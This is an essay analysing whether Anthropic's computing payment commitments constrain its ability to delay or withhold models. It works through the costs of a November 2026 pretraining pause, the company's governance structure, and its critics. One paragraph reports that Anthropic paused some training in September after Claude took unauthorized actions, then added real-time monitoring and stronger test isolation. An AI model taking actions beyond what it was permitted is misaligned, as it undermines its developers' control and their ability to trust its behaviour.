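On 30 November 2026, ten days after Anthropic closed its share sale, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

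The delay does not affect the models people already use, though the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) could be read otherwise. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the current models stay available. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on training and running models to projects that include alignment.

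Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, an average of about $8.2 billion every six weeks. Delaying a model by six weeks would not cost Anthropic that $8.2 billion, because it would owe the money anyway and would still use most of the capacity it pays for to run Claude for customers and support the research that continues.

Even as a measure of the bills, $8.2 billion is probably too high for these weeks, because it spreads the year's payments evenly when they should rise as suppliers deliver more capacity. At the third-quarter rate, six weeks of computing cost about $4.6 billion.

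Anthropic hasn't said how much capacity the pretraining run would have used. If it was a tenth, about $0.8 billion of the scheduled payments would be for that run. Those chips needn't sit idle during a delay, because Anthropic has been short of computing for its customers. At the third quarter's ratio of revenue to computing costs, $0.8 billion of capacity would support about $1.4 billion of sales. A delay could therefore raise revenue for a while if the chips set aside for pretraining can also serve customers efficiently.

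The more likely cost is sales lost later, if the next model reaches customers six weeks late. If that model would have added $13.6 billion a year, or 20% of revenue at the third-quarter pace, six weeks of those extra sales would be worth about $1.6 billion. Anthropic could lose more if customers moved to a rival in the meantime, or less if it made up the time after pretraining.

Amodei focuses instead on the time lost, calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed the chips for later stages of training. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably bring out a whistleblower. That is some reassurance, but outsiders can't see how Anthropic is using the chips.

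Anthropic had also slowed some work earlier in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that the company had paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which it tests models. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. Unlike the November delay, this pause followed incidents, so Anthropic had less choice about it.

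Both cases are evidence against the strong claim that fixed payments make it impossible to slow down. They provide much less evidence about a longer pause, or about one that Anthropic had to make with little cash left.

### Which delays threaten the revenue

A company can also finish a model and hold it back, or withdraw one that customers already use. The effects on sales are very different:

| Decision | Sales of current models | Main risk to revenue | Example from 2026 |
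|---|---|---|---|
| Delay training | Continue | The next model arrives later | The November delay |
| Hold back a finished model | Continue | Customers move to better rivals | Anthropic's most powerful model, earlier in the year |
| Withdraw a model on sale | Stop for that model | Immediate loss of sales | Two models suspended in June |

Holding back a finished model mostly threatens growth, and the effect can appear quickly. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models were weaker relative to those of OpenAI and others. Some users disliked several new versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic was still releasing models then, so a long halt would probably have hurt growth more. Anthropic can manage without that growth for a few years, but not indefinitely, because its payments rise steeply from late 2027.

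According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models on 12 June. The essay distinguishes this kind of withdrawal from a pause that a developer plans in advance, which applies to the next model before its release. Only a withdrawal immediately cuts off revenue that the developer is already using to pay its bills.

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the quarter after the suspension, but this is weak evidence that withdrawing a model does little financial harm. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's most powerful model was withheld, released and suspended within six months, so customers can't have relied on it for long. Withdrawing the models that most businesses had built into their work would be far more damaging.

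Withdrawing every model for six weeks is an extreme case that gives an upper limit. Anthropic would lose about $7.8 billion of revenue at the third-quarter pace and still owe the $8.2 billion, plus about $2.1 billion for staff and other costs. That $10.3 billion is only 4% of the cash and short-term investments it had after the share sale, and keeping its customers afterward would be much harder than paying its suppliers.

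### Who can choose to lose the revenue

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a team tests each Anthropic model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Depending on the results, Anthropic may delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. Anthropic told investors in its registration statement that it might make this kind of decision.

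Shareholders have limited grounds to object if Anthropic delays a model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests alongside the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic defines its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

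ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's high price even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors could have considered that concern. But the experts interviewed say Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding what counts as a benefit, and one of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell, expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly.

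This legal status lets the directors accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but Google, Amazon and the chip lessors can still demand every payment.

Most of the people with power over a delay are insiders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, can generally choose a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, through a share with no economic rights. Sharma notes that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for Anthropic to proceed. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the risks other developers' systems already create.

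Outside shareholders who think the trust is failing in its duty can sue to enforce its terms only if they have held, alone or as a group, at least 10% of a defined class of voting shares for a year, and they must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. This makes it difficult for shareholders to force either a release or a delay.

Sharma comes closest to a practical test of the argument about fixed payments: he wants boards to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch, including which computing bills would continue. In the harshest version, with no sales at all, Anthropic would use about $22 billion in the year to September 2027, or 9% of its cash. If revenue stayed flat, the same delay in autumn 2029 would use about $33 billion, more than a third of its remaining cash. The payments could therefore influence a decision much more in 2029 than they did in November 2026.

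### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* criticizes Anthropic for giving up a commitment in the 2023 version of its safety policy to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with safety goals that it publishes and grades itself on.

The title implies that money explains the change, and the timing is at least consistent with that. But Anthropic signed most of its computing commitments after February 2026. Competition could have led it to drop the pledge even without those contracts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against letting Amodei set the pace, and his argument doesn't depend on computing bills. He points to the race for market share and investors' money, and to the share sale Anthropic was then preparing.

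In its filing, Anthropic also puts competition first. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to speed up its own development. He concluded in October that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The November delay suggests that was too strong, although Anthropic still wants rules that bind everyone.

Amodei says Anthropic stays at the frontier because a leading company has more power to spread good safety practices. He calls this a "race to the top". For example, he asks job candidates who choose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He rejects a complete halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

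He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, he said it had delayed the first release of Claude by roughly six months, with "real commercial consequences". Anthropic was a much smaller company then and owed its suppliers far less, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would do now.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. He argues that Anthropic's approach encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and that its safety practices aren't good enough to justify this. He also points out that Amodei admits a company can lead a race to the top from second place. If so, the benefits of setting an example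 don't fully justify staying in front.

Anthropic may have bought so much computing because it had already decided to stay at the frontier, in which case the payments are more a result of the race than a cause of it. They still make that decision harder to reverse. Anthropic could have changed its mind cheaply before it signed, but now it would have to keep paying, and the disclosed terms of its largest cloud contracts include no right to cancel if it chooses to pause.

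The contracts and the two slowdowns are documented, but any effect of the payments on a particular release is inferred. The Next Web's timeline shows that Anthropic released a model it had earlier withheld, but that doesn't establish that it did so because it needed the money. Better safeguards, pressure from rivals or the coming share sale could also explain the release.

Evidence about motives would have to come from inside the company. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. If that access covers how Anthropic allocates its chips, the evaluators could check how it used the capacity it had set aside for pretraining, and whether anyone cited supplier payments when it chose a new start date.
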